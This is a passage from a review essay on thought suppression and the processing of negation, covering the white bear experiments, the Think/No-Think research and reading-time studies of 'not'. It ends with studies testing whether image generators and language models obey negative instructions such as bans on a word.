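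The evidence for rebound also has problems. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) point out in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* that this design compares one group's second period with another group's first, so fatigue could affect the result. Both groups were also trying to think of the bear, so the difference reflects how easily people could think of it when asked, not how often the thought intruded.

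A second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, repeated the procedure and added a third group. These students also tried to suppress the bear first, but were advised to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This advice did not reliably reduce white bear thoughts during suppression. Afterwards, however, this group reported the bear 21 times, compared with about 34 times for students who had suppressed it without the advice and 15 for those who had not yet suppressed it.

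The students without a Volkswagen had also reported the bear more often than the others during suppression, so they may just have been more inclined to ring the bell. Wegner and colleagues checked this by timing how long each group talked about the bear. After suppression, the students without a Volkswagen talked about it for 116 seconds and the other two groups for about 65 seconds each, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

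### Wegner's theory of two processes

Wegner later proposed a general explanation in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). When people try to suppress a thought, an operating process searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process, which takes much less effort, checks for the forbidden thought to tell when the search needs to resume. But checking for thoughts of a white bear requires keeping the idea of one easy to bring to mind.

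The theory predicts immediate enhancement under cognitive load. Suppose someone trying not to think of a white bear also has to remember a nine-digit number. Remembering the number uses the mental capacity needed to search for other thoughts, while the check for the bear continues almost unaffected. The bear then comes to mind easily, and few other thoughts are available to replace it. Without the number, the search should work and the person should mostly avoid thinking of the bear.

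In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) attributes rebound to the check continuing after the search ends. When people stop trying to suppress the thought of the bear, they stop looking for other things to think about, but the bear still comes to mind easily for as long as the check continues. Wang and colleagues instead attribute rebound to associations that people form while distracting themselves, an idea from the 1987 paper. Since that explanation doesn't need a monitoring process, the effect of load is a better test of the theory than rebound.

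In an early test, described in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to make their mood better or worse. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do, but when they had to rehearse a nine-digit number, their reported mood moved opposite to the direction they intended.

### Three meta-analyses

According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, a meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined the results of 28 studies of thought suppression and found that people had the target thought less often while suppressing it and more often afterwards. This rebound was small to moderate, and it was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though only a few studies included them.

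Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012), in *Psychopathology and thought suppression*, also found mostly small differences between clinical groups. During suppression, the thought came back somewhat less in people with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder than in people without a disorder. As in the earlier meta-analysis, suppression reduced target thoughts while it lasted.

Wang and colleagues objected that neither meta-analysis had given separate results for suppression under cognitive load. Their own meta-analysis covers 31 studies and expresses each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means that the suppressing group had more target thoughts, or that the target came to mind more easily.

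| When measured | Comparisons | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | +0.34 | +0.07 to +0.61 |
| After suppression | 41 | +0.19 | +0.02 to +0.35 |

These averages fit the theory, but they may be inflated. Small studies are more likely to give extreme results by chance, and journals tend to publish striking results. If the smallest studies report the largest effects, a statistical correction can estimate what a very precise study would find. Wang and colleagues found this pattern for suppression without load and for rebound. The correction shrank the effect of suppression without load to −0.53, which still means that suppression clearly worked. It shrank the rebound to −0.07, which is not significantly different from zero.

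The correction is unreliable when results vary this widely, so it can't prove that rebound doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues call for large preregistered experiments, in which researchers commit to their methods and analyses in advance. It is also unclear how long any rebound lasts, because hardly anyone has measured it for more than ten minutes.

### What suppression is compared with

The figure of −1.38 exaggerates how well suppression works, because Wang and colleagues included only studies in which the comparison group tried to concentrate on the target. Comparing an image prompt that forbids a lamp with one that requests it exaggerates the effect of forbidding it in the same way. Still, Niczyporuk writes that people usually have fewer target thoughts during suppression, even when the comparison group is free to think about anything. Suppression therefore probably does usually work while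 people are attempting it.

The choice of comparison matters more under load, because load also makes it harder to concentrate. Suppose that without load, people left to think freely have 10 target thoughts, those suppressing have 4, and those concentrating have 15. Under load, the suppressing group has 8 and the concentrating group has 6, while the free-thinking group still has 10. Wang and colleagues would count this as immediate enhancement, because the suppressing group now has more target thoughts than the concentrating group. But it still has fewer than the free-thinking group, so suppression has become less effective without backfiring.

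The studies with load also measured thoughts differently. Five of the seven comparisons with load used measures other than people's own reports, such as reaction times, and all five showed enhancement. The other two relied on self-reports, and both showed fewer target thoughts during suppression. Of the 35 comparisons without load, 34 relied on self-reports. The exception, from a 1991 study by Merckelbach and colleagues, showed enhancement of 0.99. The apparent effect of load could therefore come partly from how researchers measured thoughts. Wang and colleagues suggest that enhancement may require both load and an indirect measure, but seven comparisons are too few to separate their effects.

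Results for rebound also differ by type of measure. In 19 of the 41 comparisons, people who had suppressed the target had fewer thoughts of it afterwards, and all 19 relied on self-reports. The four comparisons that used other measures all showed rebound, with effects from 0.60 to 0.94. Suppression might make an idea easier to activate without making people consciously think of it more often. For example, someone could recognize the word "bear" on a screen unusually fast but not think about bears more than usual.

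Suppression without load generally succeeded, but a much longer study by Trinder and Salkovskis was an exception. In it, 32 people recorded their own unwanted thoughts for four days, and those who suppressed them had many more than those who concentrated on them (d = 1.67). The researchers imposed no load, but four days of ordinary life contain plenty of distractions. Most of the other experiments lasted about five minutes, so they provide little evidence about suppression over days.

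In *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear*, Kolbeinsson, Asutay and colleagues (2022) had people memorize letters while a noise played in the background. Some were told to shut out the noise, while a comparison group was given no instruction about it. Those told to shut it out later rated a neutral noise no louder than the comparison group did, but in a second experiment they rated an unpleasant noise, resembling tinnitus, as louder. This is mixed support for rebound, and it concerns a real sound rather than a thought.

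### Problems with counting thoughts

In December 2025, Niczyporuk reviewed this research and concluded that healthy people can suppress thoughts and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the paradoxical effects. One reason is that lapses are hard to measure. Only the participant knows whether they thought of a bear, and someone who wants to do well may not report every lapse. It is also unclear what counts as a lapse. One person might ring the bell for a thought about the bear's teeth, or for briefly remembering the instruction, while another ignores both.

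Indirect measures avoid some of these difficulties. In a lexical decision task, for example, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word, and a quick response to "bear" suggests that the idea is active. Studies with such measures usually find paradoxical effects. But Niczyporuk notes that many of them do not compare their results with self-reports, and that those that do often fail to find the expected correlation.

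Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, criticize the original instructions. "Try not to think" doesn't specify a method, so one person might block out all thoughts while another daydreams about dinner. Asking people to ring a bell "every time" the bear comes to mind also implies that they will fail. Mamat and colleagues favor suppression as a treatment, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the instructions do have both problems.

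They also question why load produces enhancement. Remembering a number or answering questions makes people switch repeatedly between tasks, and each switch interrupts the suppression. The enhancement may come from these interruptions rather than from a shortage of mental capacity. A steady second task that requires no switching would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Other explanations for rebound

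Wegner and colleagues originally explained rebound by links between the suppressed thought and the distracting thoughts. Someone avoiding the white bear looks at the light switch, then at other things in the room. Each of these things becomes associated with the bear and later serves as a reminder of it. A person who always turns to a red Volkswagen forms fewer such links, which would explain the smaller rebound in that group. The explanation also predicts that students who mentioned the Volkswagen more would have fewer white bear thoughts later, but they did not reliably have fewer. With 17 students in the group, that result is weak evidence either way.

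Another explanation is reactance, the urge to do something because somebody has forbidden it. Wegner and colleagues doubted this because an order to think of the bear also restricts people's freedom. If reactance were the cause, students given that order should have avoided thinking of the bear in the next period about as strongly as students forbidden to think of it turned to the thought, but they did not.

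Reactance may still affect thoughts during suppression. *Taming the white bear* compared the usual instruction with one that added permission to think of the bear if necessary. People with permission reported an average of 2.98 lapses, against 4.62 for the others. The difference arose mostly under load. If the four groups were equal in size, the published averages imply that load raised lapses from 3.2 to about 6.0 under the usual instruction, but only from about 2.8 to 3.2 with permission. Some of the harm attributed to load may therefore depend on how strictly the experimenter words the prohibition. Permission may also have made people less watchful for lapses, so that they reported fewer.

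A third possibility is that people draw conclusions from their own failures. In Förster and Liberman's motivational inference model, someone who keeps thinking of the bear concludes that they must want to think of it, and does so once the ban ends. According to Niczyporuk, this model explains some results that Wegner's theory does not. It implies that people who fail more often during suppression should have a larger rebound. In the 1987 experiments, the correlation between thoughts during and after suppression was −0.10 in one group of 17 and 0.23 in another. Neither correlation was significant, so they don't support the model, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in groups this small.

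### Think/No-Think experiments

In 2001, Anderson and Green introduced a procedure that tests memory instead of counting thoughts. People learn several dozen pairs of words, such as "jacket" and "gum". The experimenter then shows "jacket" repeatedly, for a few seconds each time, and the person must keep "gum" out of mind. For other pairs, the person has to recall the second word. A third set of pairs, the baseline, does not appear in this phase. Finally, the experimenter gives an unexpected memory test on every pair.

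People usually recall fewer of the suppressed words than of the baseline words, an effect called suppression-induced forgetting. People first learned the baseline words in the same way, but then neither practiced nor suppressed them, so the difference suggests that suppression reduced recall. Comparing suppressed words with practiced words would not show this, because practice improves memory and could explain the difference by itself.

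Suppression might only have weakened the link between "jacket" and "gum". To check, experimenters also use a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for the suppressed word "roach". People usually have trouble recalling suppressed words from new cues too, which suggests that the words themselves have become harder to retrieve. But Niczyporuk describes the effect with new cues as less robust.

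Other results support the view that people are actively stopping retrieval. With repeated attempts, the unwanted word comes to mind less often. The forgetting persists when experimenters pay people for each word they recall, so participants are probably not just withholding answers. Brain scans show activity in the right prefrontal cortex and reduced activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in retrieving memories. Both predict how much people later forget.

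Two meta-analyses found small to moderate forgetting in healthy people. One of them found no significant effect in a combined group of people with psychological disorders or milder symptoms. Several laboratories, including those of Bulevich, Hertel and Wessel, have also failed to find the effect in healthy people. Niczyporuk considers the forgetting effect more reliable than rebound, because failures to find it are rarer and there are fewer signs of publication bias. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether the effect is reliable.

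Supporters offer many reasons for the failures, including tired or uncooperative participants, the choice of words and the experimenter's behavior. Any of these could explain a particular failure, but together they make the effect hard to disprove, because a critic's experiment will nearly always have one of these flaws. A preregistered replication at many sites, still under way when Niczyporuk wrote, should be more informative.

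The two procedures seem to produce opposite effects after suppression, but the tasks are very different. White bear participants avoid one thought for minutes, while Think/No-Think participants avoid about a dozen words for a few seconds at a time. The instructions also differ in a way that matters for prompts. "Do not think of a white bear" names the target, whereas in Think/No-Think the experimenter shows "jacket" without mentioning "gum". Anderson and Huddleston argue that naming the target makes the white bear task inherently difficult, because people have to remember what they must not think about.

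Niczyporuk replies that people usually manage to reduce thoughts of the bear even though the instruction names it. Naming may make suppression harder without making it fail. Comparing the white bear and Think/No-Think procedures can't show how much harder, because they differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the Think/No-Think procedure and show the word to be suppressed ("gum") alongside its cue ("jacket") in half of the suppression trials.

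### Direct suppression and thought substitution

People can keep "gum" out of mind in two ways. In direct suppression, they look at "jacket" and block whatever it brings to mind, without putting anything in its place. In thought substitution, they think of something else, such as "zip". Both methods lead to forgetting, though probably for different reasons. Researchers think direct suppression inhibits the memory itself. After substitution, "jacket" may bring back "zip", which interferes with recalling "gum". Most of the evidence from brain scans concerns direct suppression.

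The red Volkswagen is an example of thought substitution. Wang and colleagues excluded such experiments from their meta-analysis, arguing that a person with a fixed distractor is trying to think of something, which is closer to concentration than to suppression. Their estimates therefore apply to people who have to find their own distractions.

Some therapies use a form of substitution. A patient who tends to brood can plan in advance which thought to turn to when a warning sign appears. Niczyporuk notes that this resembles the Think/No-Think method, though the therapists do not present it as suppression.

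### Training people to suppress their fears

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested whether practicing direct suppression helps or harms people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed future events they feared, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and chose a reminder word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 suppressed fears and 59 suppressed neutral events. In each trial, they saw a reminder for four seconds, recognized the event and stopped themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times per event.

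Immediately after training, participants recalled fewer key details of the suppressed events than of baseline events that they had listed but not practiced. The suppressed events had also become less vivid and less upsetting than the baseline events. Rebound was no more common than would be expected by chance. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, 6 found the suppressed fears more vivid afterwards, and 5 found the baseline fears more vivid. Fifteen people reported more anxiety about suppressed fears, and fifteen about baseline fears. With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest increase in risk.

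After three months, suppressed and baseline events no longer differed detectably in recall, vividness or emotional effect. Both were still less vivid than before training, so the fears had not rebounded. Participants had reported less anxiety, negative emotion and depression after training, and the improvement in depression was still present at three months. Those with high anxiety or pandemic-related posttraumatic stress benefited most.

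The lasting benefit therefore can't simply be due to participants still remembering the suppressed fears less well than the others. They may have kept using the method on new worries. Mamat and colleagues report that over 80% of participants said they used it in daily life. Expectations are another possible cause. The group that suppressed neutral events controls for training in general, but participants who suppressed their fears might have expected more relief.

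The trial also doesn't establish that suppression is what made the fears less upsetting. During training, participants saw a reminder of each suppressed fear 36 times but saw no reminders of the baseline fears. Repeated contact with a reminder can reduce fear by itself, which is part of the reasoning behind exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what distresses them. A group that saw the reminders without trying to suppress anything would separate the two effects.

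Many therapists discourage suppression because patients with posttraumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder try it and still have unwanted thoughts, and guidelines recommend exposure therapy as a first treatment for both disorders. High scores on a questionnaire called the White Bear Suppression Inventory are associated with depression and anxiety, which seems to support the therapists. But some of its questions are about having unwanted thoughts, not suppressing them. Niczyporuk finds that when researchers score the two kinds of question separately, the suppression scores are usually not linked to symptoms. The questionnaire results may therefore mean only that people with these disorders have more unwanted thoughts to suppress.

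## Experiments on how people understand negation

A person can understand a negation without trying to suppress anything. Someone who reads "the door is not open" has no reason to avoid thinking of an open door, and thinking of one may even help. In *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates*, Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006) discuss a character who notices that a door is not open. The sentence hints that he wants it open, so readers who have an open door in mind are better prepared for him to open it.

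The word "not" doesn't always make the negated thing harder to bring to mind. After reading that Mary bakes bread but no cookies, people find "cookies" harder to bring to mind than "bread". But after reading that Elisabeth burns the letters but not the photographs, they find "photographs" no harder to bring to mind than "letters", presumably because the photographs still exist.

Psychologists disagree about whether people who read "the door is not open" always think of an open door first. If they do, nobody can understand a negative instruction without briefly thinking of what it prohibits.

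### Checking sentences against pictures

In 1972, Clark and Chase timed people as they compared sentences with simple pictures. In the version that Psychology Software Tools distributes, the screen shows a star and a plus sign, one above the other, and then a sentence about their positions. The person presses one key for "true" and another for "false".

People confirm true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones. With negative sentences, the order usually reverses. For example, when a star is above a plus, people take longer to confirm "The plus is not above the star" than to reject "The star is not above the plus".

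Clark and Chase explained this pattern by adding up mental steps. In their model, people split a negative sentence into a core statement ("the plus is above the star") and a separate "not". They start with the provisional answer "true" and compare the core with the picture. A mismatch reverses the answer and takes extra time, f. Dealing with the "not" reverses it again and takes extra time, n. With t as the time for everything else, the model predicts:

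| Sentence, when the star is above the plus | Correct answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | True | t |
| The plus is above the star | False | t + f |
| The star is not above the plus | False | t + n |
| The plus is not above the star | True | t + f + n |

If t is 1.8 seconds, f is 0.2 and n is 0.7, the true negative sentence takes 2.7 seconds and the false one takes 2.5. Clark and Chase also found that people processed "above" faster than "below", which suggested that they treat "below" partly as "not above".

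But people do not always follow these steps. In some experiments they responded faster to true sentences than to false ones, whether or not the sentence contained "not". They may have worked out in advance that if the plus is not above the star, the star must be above the plus, and then looked for that arrangement.

A more basic objection is that the task measures more than understanding. *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension* argues that such models describe how people check a sentence they have already understood. Much of the extra time could therefore come from deciding whether to answer "true" or "false". Later experiments avoided this problem by not asking for that decision.

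### First the open door, then the closed one

In *Experiential simulations of negated text information*, Kaup, Yaxley and colleagues (2007) had 40 students read sentences such as "There was no eagle in the sky". Each student pressed a key after understanding the sentence, saw a picture 250 milliseconds later, and had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. For a picture of an eagle, the correct answer was yes whatever the bird's posture, but students responded in 811 milliseconds on average when the picture matched the negated scene, such as an eagle with outstretched wings, and in 889 when it did not.

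The students answered comprehension questions about negative sentences about as accurately as questions about affirmative ones (80% and 77%), so they had not simply overlooked the "no". A second experiment found a similar difference with "The eagle was not in the sky".

The door experiment tested what happens later. Students read German sentences such as "The door was not open" and then named the object in a picture, which showed the door either open or closed. Half of the 112 students saw the picture 750 milliseconds after pressing the key, and the other half saw it after 1,500. The table gives the average naming times in milliseconds.

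| Sentence and delay | Picture of the actual state | Picture of the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, 750 ms | 619 | 642 |
| Negative, 750 ms | 643 | 648 |
| Affirmative, 1,500 ms | 624 | 626 |
| Negative, 1,500 ms | 611 | 634 |

After a negative sentence, the picture had no reliable effect on naming speed at the shorter delay. At the longer delay, students named the door faster when the picture showed it closed, as the sentence implied.

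Kaup and colleagues combine these findings into a two-step account, in which a reader of "The door was not open" first imagines an open door and then a closed one. In the eagle study, they also propose how the reader rejects the first image. If a ranger looks up and there is no eagle in the sky, the reader imagines the ranger and the sky, and separately imagines an eagle in the sky, but never adds the eagle to the main scene. The difference between the two images represents the negation.

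Word association could also explain the evidence for the first step. The words "eagle" and "sky" might bring a flying eagle to mind even if picturing one isn't necessary for understanding "no". Association cannot explain why students later named the closed door faster, since the sentence contained the word "open".

The timing of the shift is also uncertain. In the door experiment, pictures of the negated state never had an advantage, so the evidence for the full sequence comes only from combining experiments with different sentences and tasks. The test for a shift between the two delays narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers averaged the results by participant (p = 0.057). Each delay began only after the student pressed the key, so it does not show how long the student took to understand the sentence.

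Kaup and colleagues also checked whether readers suppress the image of the open door. If they did, naming an open door after "not open" should take longer than naming an object the sentence had not mentioned. It took much less time. But readers had just read the word "door", which could have hidden a small amount of suppression.

### When "not" takes effect at once

Brain recordings can track understanding while a person reads. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that usually peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before.

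In 1983, Fischler and colleagues recorded the N400, an early brain response, as people read sentences such as "A robin is not a tree". The word "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" both with and without "not", even though "not" makes "tree" the correct ending. The N400 therefore seemed not to reflect the negation. When BERT completed the same sentences, even its final answers did not reflect the "not".

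But hardly anyone would say that a robin is not a tree. People normally deny something that a listener might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish". *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) tested whether the oddness of the sentences had caused the earlier result. It used natural negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and equally true but odd ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". People had rated the sentences for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the natural ones averaged 3.9 and the odd ones 1.9.

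If early processing ignores "not", true negations should always produce a larger N400 than false ones. In the natural sentences, the 24 participants showed the opposite pattern. For example, "dangerous" produced a smaller N400 than "safe" after "scuba-diving isn't very". The difference between true and false words was as large as in sentences without a negation. In the odd sentences, true and false words produced similar responses.

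Nieuwland and Kuperberg's result is strong evidence that people can use "not" immediately. It does not prove that they skip the first step of thinking of the un-negated idea, because a reader could think of danger as soon as scuba-diving comes up and still be ready for the sentence to deny it. Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that people may sometimes process negation in two stages. They also suggest that the strong association between "robin" and "bird" may largely explain the 1983 results.

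The distinction between natural and odd negations also matters when comparing people with models. "Birds cannot ...", which Kassner and Schütze gave to BERT, is an odd way to start a sentence, so people's early responses to it might also be poor. If Basmov and colleagues are right that programmers forbid what models already tend to do, most negative instructions in real prompts are probably natural. But even natural negations seem to fail with image generators, which often drew laces when users asked for shoes without them.

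### The question a negative sentence seems to answer

Tian, Breheny and Ferguson (2010), in *Why We Simulate Negated Information*, explain the eagle result differently. They argue that people interpret a sentence as the answer to a question, and infer the question if nobody has asked one. From "Mike didn't iron his shirt", readers infer the question "Did Mike iron his shirt?", which brings an ironed shirt to mind. In their account, the image comes from the question and is not a required step in understanding "not".

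To test this, they changed the implied question while keeping the negation. "It was Mike who didn't iron his shirt" presupposes that somebody left a shirt unironed and answers the question "Who didn't iron his shirt?" If their account is right, people should picture a crumpled shirt when they read this version. If understanding "not" always requires imagining the opposite first, people should start by picturing an ironed shirt for both versions.

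Forty people read both types of sentence and saw a picture of the object in one of its two states 250 milliseconds after pressing a key. As in the eagle experiment, they judged whether the sentence had mentioned the object. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Sentence | Ironed shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Mike didn't iron his shirt | 992 | 1,054 |
| It was Mike who didn't iron his shirt | 1,074 | 1,007 |

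The wording reversed which picture was easier. In a follow-up with affirmative sentences, the ironed shirt was easier with both wordings, which ruled out crumpled shirts simply being easier to recognize.

The difference between the two wordings was statistically reliable. The advantage of the crumpled shirt in the second row is less certain. It was significant when Tian and colleagues averaged by participant but not when they averaged by sentence (p = 0.76), so a few sentences may account for much of it. People also read at their own pace, so they may have spent longer on the more complex wording and completed both steps before the picture appeared. Comparing reading times would help test this.

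According to the two-step account, a person has to think of Paris to understand the instruction "Do not say Paris". According to the pragmatic account, whether they think of Paris depends on the context, though the word "Paris" might still bring the city to mind by association.

### Negations with a ready opposite

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, tested whether people store a negation differently when the negated word has a ready opposite. "Guilty" has "innocent", but "romantic" has no opposite that most people would name. A person might store "not guilty" as "innocent", or might store it as "guilty" with a "not" attached, and could later forget the "not".

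The experiment used Hebrew descriptions of people. For some traits, such as warm, more than 80% of people in a preliminary test agreed on an opposite, in this case cold. Other traits, such as responsible, had no agreed opposite. Each of 224 students read descriptions using only one of these two types of trait, some affirmative and some negated, and judged whether various behaviors fitted the descriptions.

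When a negated trait had a ready opposite, students responded faster to behaviors that fitted the negation, such as forgetting where the car keys are for "not tidy". When the trait had no ready opposite, they responded faster to behaviors that fitted the trait itself. "Not responsible" therefore seems to have brought responsible behavior to mind, even though the students understood the description and judged the behavior correctly.

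After a five-minute task with letters, the students took a surprise memory test on the descriptions. The table shows what they wrote for the negated ones.

| What the student wrote | Ready opposite ("not warm") | No ready opposite ("not responsible") |
|---|---|---|
| The original negation | 70% | 62% |
| The opposite ("cold") | 13% | none |
| The trait without "not" ("warm", "responsible") | 14% | 38% |
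| The wrong negation ("not cold") | 3% | none |

If "cold" is counted as correct, students remembered the meaning of 83% of negations with a ready opposite and 62% of the others. They correctly recalled 91% and 93% of the affirmative descriptions for these two kinds of trait, so the traits themselves were about equally memorable.

The response times are better evidence than the memory test that people convert a negation into its opposite. Mayo and colleagues take answers such as "cold" as a sign of this conversion, but students who dropped the "not" wrote "warm" about as often as "cold", as they would if they were guessing. Answers such as "cold" account for most of the 21-point difference, because students recalled the original negation only 8 points more often when it had a ready opposite.

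People can forget a negation in other settings too. Mayo and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people watched a video of an apartment and correctly said that it did not contain certain objects, such as a hat rack. After a 20-minute distraction, they falsely recognized those objects more often than absent objects they had not been asked about. However, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) report that negating something can impair memory for it, so people may sometimes forget the object as well as the negation.

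Losing the "not" resembles what happened in *Negation Neglect*, where models learned false claims from documents that labelled those claims as false. But those models learned correctly when the negation was part of the statement, as in "did not win", which is the kind of negation the students had trouble with.

### How "not" changes an adjective

Even when a word has an obvious opposite, that opposite may mean something stronger than the negation. A meal that is "not good" could be average rather than bad. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) studied how people arrive at such meanings. In an online experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and moved a mouse to rate their meaning on a scale, for example from bad to good.

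When a phrase contained "not", people first moved the mouse towards the side that matched the adjective, from 450 to 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds, they moved it towards the opposite side. Their final rating of "not good" was still less extreme than their rating of "bad". A replication with 55 people found the same sequence, but the turn came later, at 910 milliseconds.

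The researchers then recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 26 people as they read similar phrases. Using recordings from phrases without "not", they trained a program to distinguish adjectives such as "good" and "bright" from their opposites. On negated phrases, the program did better than chance at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. It would usually have been wrong if "not" had turned the representation of "good" into that of "bad".

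However, a second classifier, trained on both kinds of phrase, was less accurate on the negated ones between 130 and 190 milliseconds. This suggests that "not" weakens an adjective's representation almost immediately, whereas under the two-step account it would be unchanged at first.

That difference lasted only 60 milliseconds and was only just significant (p = 0.04). The brain recordings also didn't show the later shift towards the opposite seen in the mouse movements. This may be because people rated each phrase with the mouse but only answered a yes-or-no question during the recordings. In their commentary *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) emphasize that people first interpret negated adjectives as affirmative, which describes the mouse movements better than the early brain activity.

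The results may not apply to every negation. Zuanazzi and colleagues used only adjectives with a middle ground between opposites and presented them without context. They note that pairs such as "dead" and "alive" might work differently, because "not dead" can only mean "alive".

"Not good" can have a moderate meaning, so weakening "good" can be the correct interpretation. Banning a word in a language model often has a similar effect, lowering the word's probability without removing it. But a ban on saying "Paris" excludes the word entirely, so making it less likely is not enough.

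In the recordings, phrases with "not" also increased beta activity, a brain rhythm of roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second, in areas that control movement. Negation may therefore be linked to suppression, since beta activity often rises when people hold back an action, and *Contrastive Verbal Guidance* (2025) cites other studies in which negation inhibited actions. But beta activity also changes with attention and surprise, so the increase does not show that understanding "not" requires suppression.

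### Newer tests of the two-step account

*Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* (2024) calls the timing of negation a "vigorously debated issue". *Looks at what isn't there* (2024) tracked people's gaze on a blank screen as they processed negations in Croatian, their first language, and English, their second. They never looked more towards the negated state than towards the actual one. This is evidence against the idea that people, even in a second language, must first think of the negated state. It does not rule out a brief thought of that state that doesn't affect eye movements.

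Negation can take up mental resources even when people understand it correctly. *Benefiting from binary negations* (2024) measured how quickly people took in objects on a screen while following instructions with or without a negation. Negation slowed them by an average of 6.8 objects per second. The slowdown exceeded 10 objects per second the first time a negation appeared and shrank over the next four repetitions, but did not disappear.

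The results fit two explanations. Processing "not" may leave less capacity for seeing, or people may have mistakenly attended to the objects the instruction ruled out, which would be closer to the problem in the white bear experiments.

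## White bear experiments run on models

Several studies have given models a version of the white bear task, and some report that models share the human difficulty. Whether they do depends on what the ban is compared with. A prompt that bans mentioning white bears both introduces the words "white bear" and forbids them, so comparing it with a prompt that never mentions bears measures the two effects together. Immediate enhancement in people concerns only the effect of forbidding, because everyone in those experiments had heard about the bear. The closest equivalent for a model is to compare the ban with a prompt that mentions the bear without forbidding or requesting it, which most of these studies don't do.

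### Pictures of despair without a cat

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pictures of an abstract idea without a particular object, such as despair without a cat, and checked the results by hand. The unwanted object appeared in 75.5% of cases. They did not generate pictures of despair alone for comparison, but few of those would contain a cat. Naming the unwanted object therefore probably backfired in many cases, as with the horses that Huang and colleagues later found in pictures of bathrooms.

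Hwang and colleagues tried two new wordings based on ideas from therapy. The first, inspired by mindfulness, which directs attention to the present moment, added a definition of the abstract word, such as the loss of hope for "despair". This raised the share of pictures without the object from 24.5% to 34.9%. The second, inspired by techniques for diverting attention, requested a different object "instead of" the unwanted one, which raised the share to 48.2%.

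Asking for a different object resembles telling students to think of a red Volkswagen, but the students benefited mainly after they stopped trying to suppress the thought, whereas a generator given a second object has something else to draw. The new prompts were also longer, and Hwang and colleagues did not test whether adding irrelevant words would have helped as much.

They blame the text encoder. In CLIP, the vector for a phrase of the form "despair not cat" was much closer to the sum of the two words' vectors (similarity 0.79) than to their difference (0.27), as if the encoder had added the cat instead of removing it. However, CLIP tends to give all texts somewhat similar vectors, and subtracting one from another cancels what they share, so the difference would match almost any phrase poorly.

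### Distracting text after a ban

Mann and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of cognitive load by placing distractor text after a negative instruction. One of their prompts asks for text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep" and continues with the distractor "Cows and pigs are often raised for food." They then computed the probability that "sheep" would come next. Semantic distractors discuss the topic, syntactic ones are grammatical but have little content, and repetitive ones restate the surrounding text. The distractors ranged from 0 to 1,024 tokens in length. They ran about 5,000 prompts on nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

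In full, their rebound measure, in bits, is

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(ℓ) − μ

where p(ℓ) is the forbidden word's probability after a distractor of length ℓ, and μ is the average of log₂ p over the longest 5% of distractors. They express ℓ as a rank from 0 to 1 among the lengths used for that model.

On this measure, semantic distractors produced the most rebound, followed by syntactic distractors and then repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or negative rebound. Mann and colleagues conclude that a ban makes models more likely to produce the forbidden word, and they present the same main findings in a later conference version.

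Every prompt behind this measure contains the ban and none lifts it, so the measure corresponds to neither enhancement nor rebound in people. It only tracks how the word's probability changes as more text follows the ban. That probability could fall because language models often favor words that have just appeared. A sentence about cows and pigs also makes "sheep" a likely next word whether or not the prompt forbids it, which could explain why semantic distractors had the largest effect. The paper's second score, which compares the ban with neutral text, could separate these effects from the effect of the ban, but the paper's tables don't include results for it.

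Even taken at face value, the results don't fit Wegner's theory, which predicts more thoughts of the target under load. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractor lengths, so the forbidden word was most probable when there was little distracting text. Five of the nine models are also plain text predictors that were never trained to follow instructions, so the ban may have affected them only as more text about sheep.

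To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Disabling most heads made almost no difference to the forbidden word's score, but disabling a few changed it by up to 4 logits. Between 15 and 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the score most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. In Rana's experiment on Qwen, however, the push towards the forbidden word came mainly from feed-forward networks.

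Mann and colleagues describe a few heads in the middle layers overriding earlier suppression. But they counted slightly more heads that lowered the banned word's probability (29.7%) than raised it (26.7%). They also do not report repeating the test on prompts without a ban, so the heads that raised the score for "sheep" may promote any word that fits the topic or has recently appeared.

### Recovering a forbidden concept from a model's internal states

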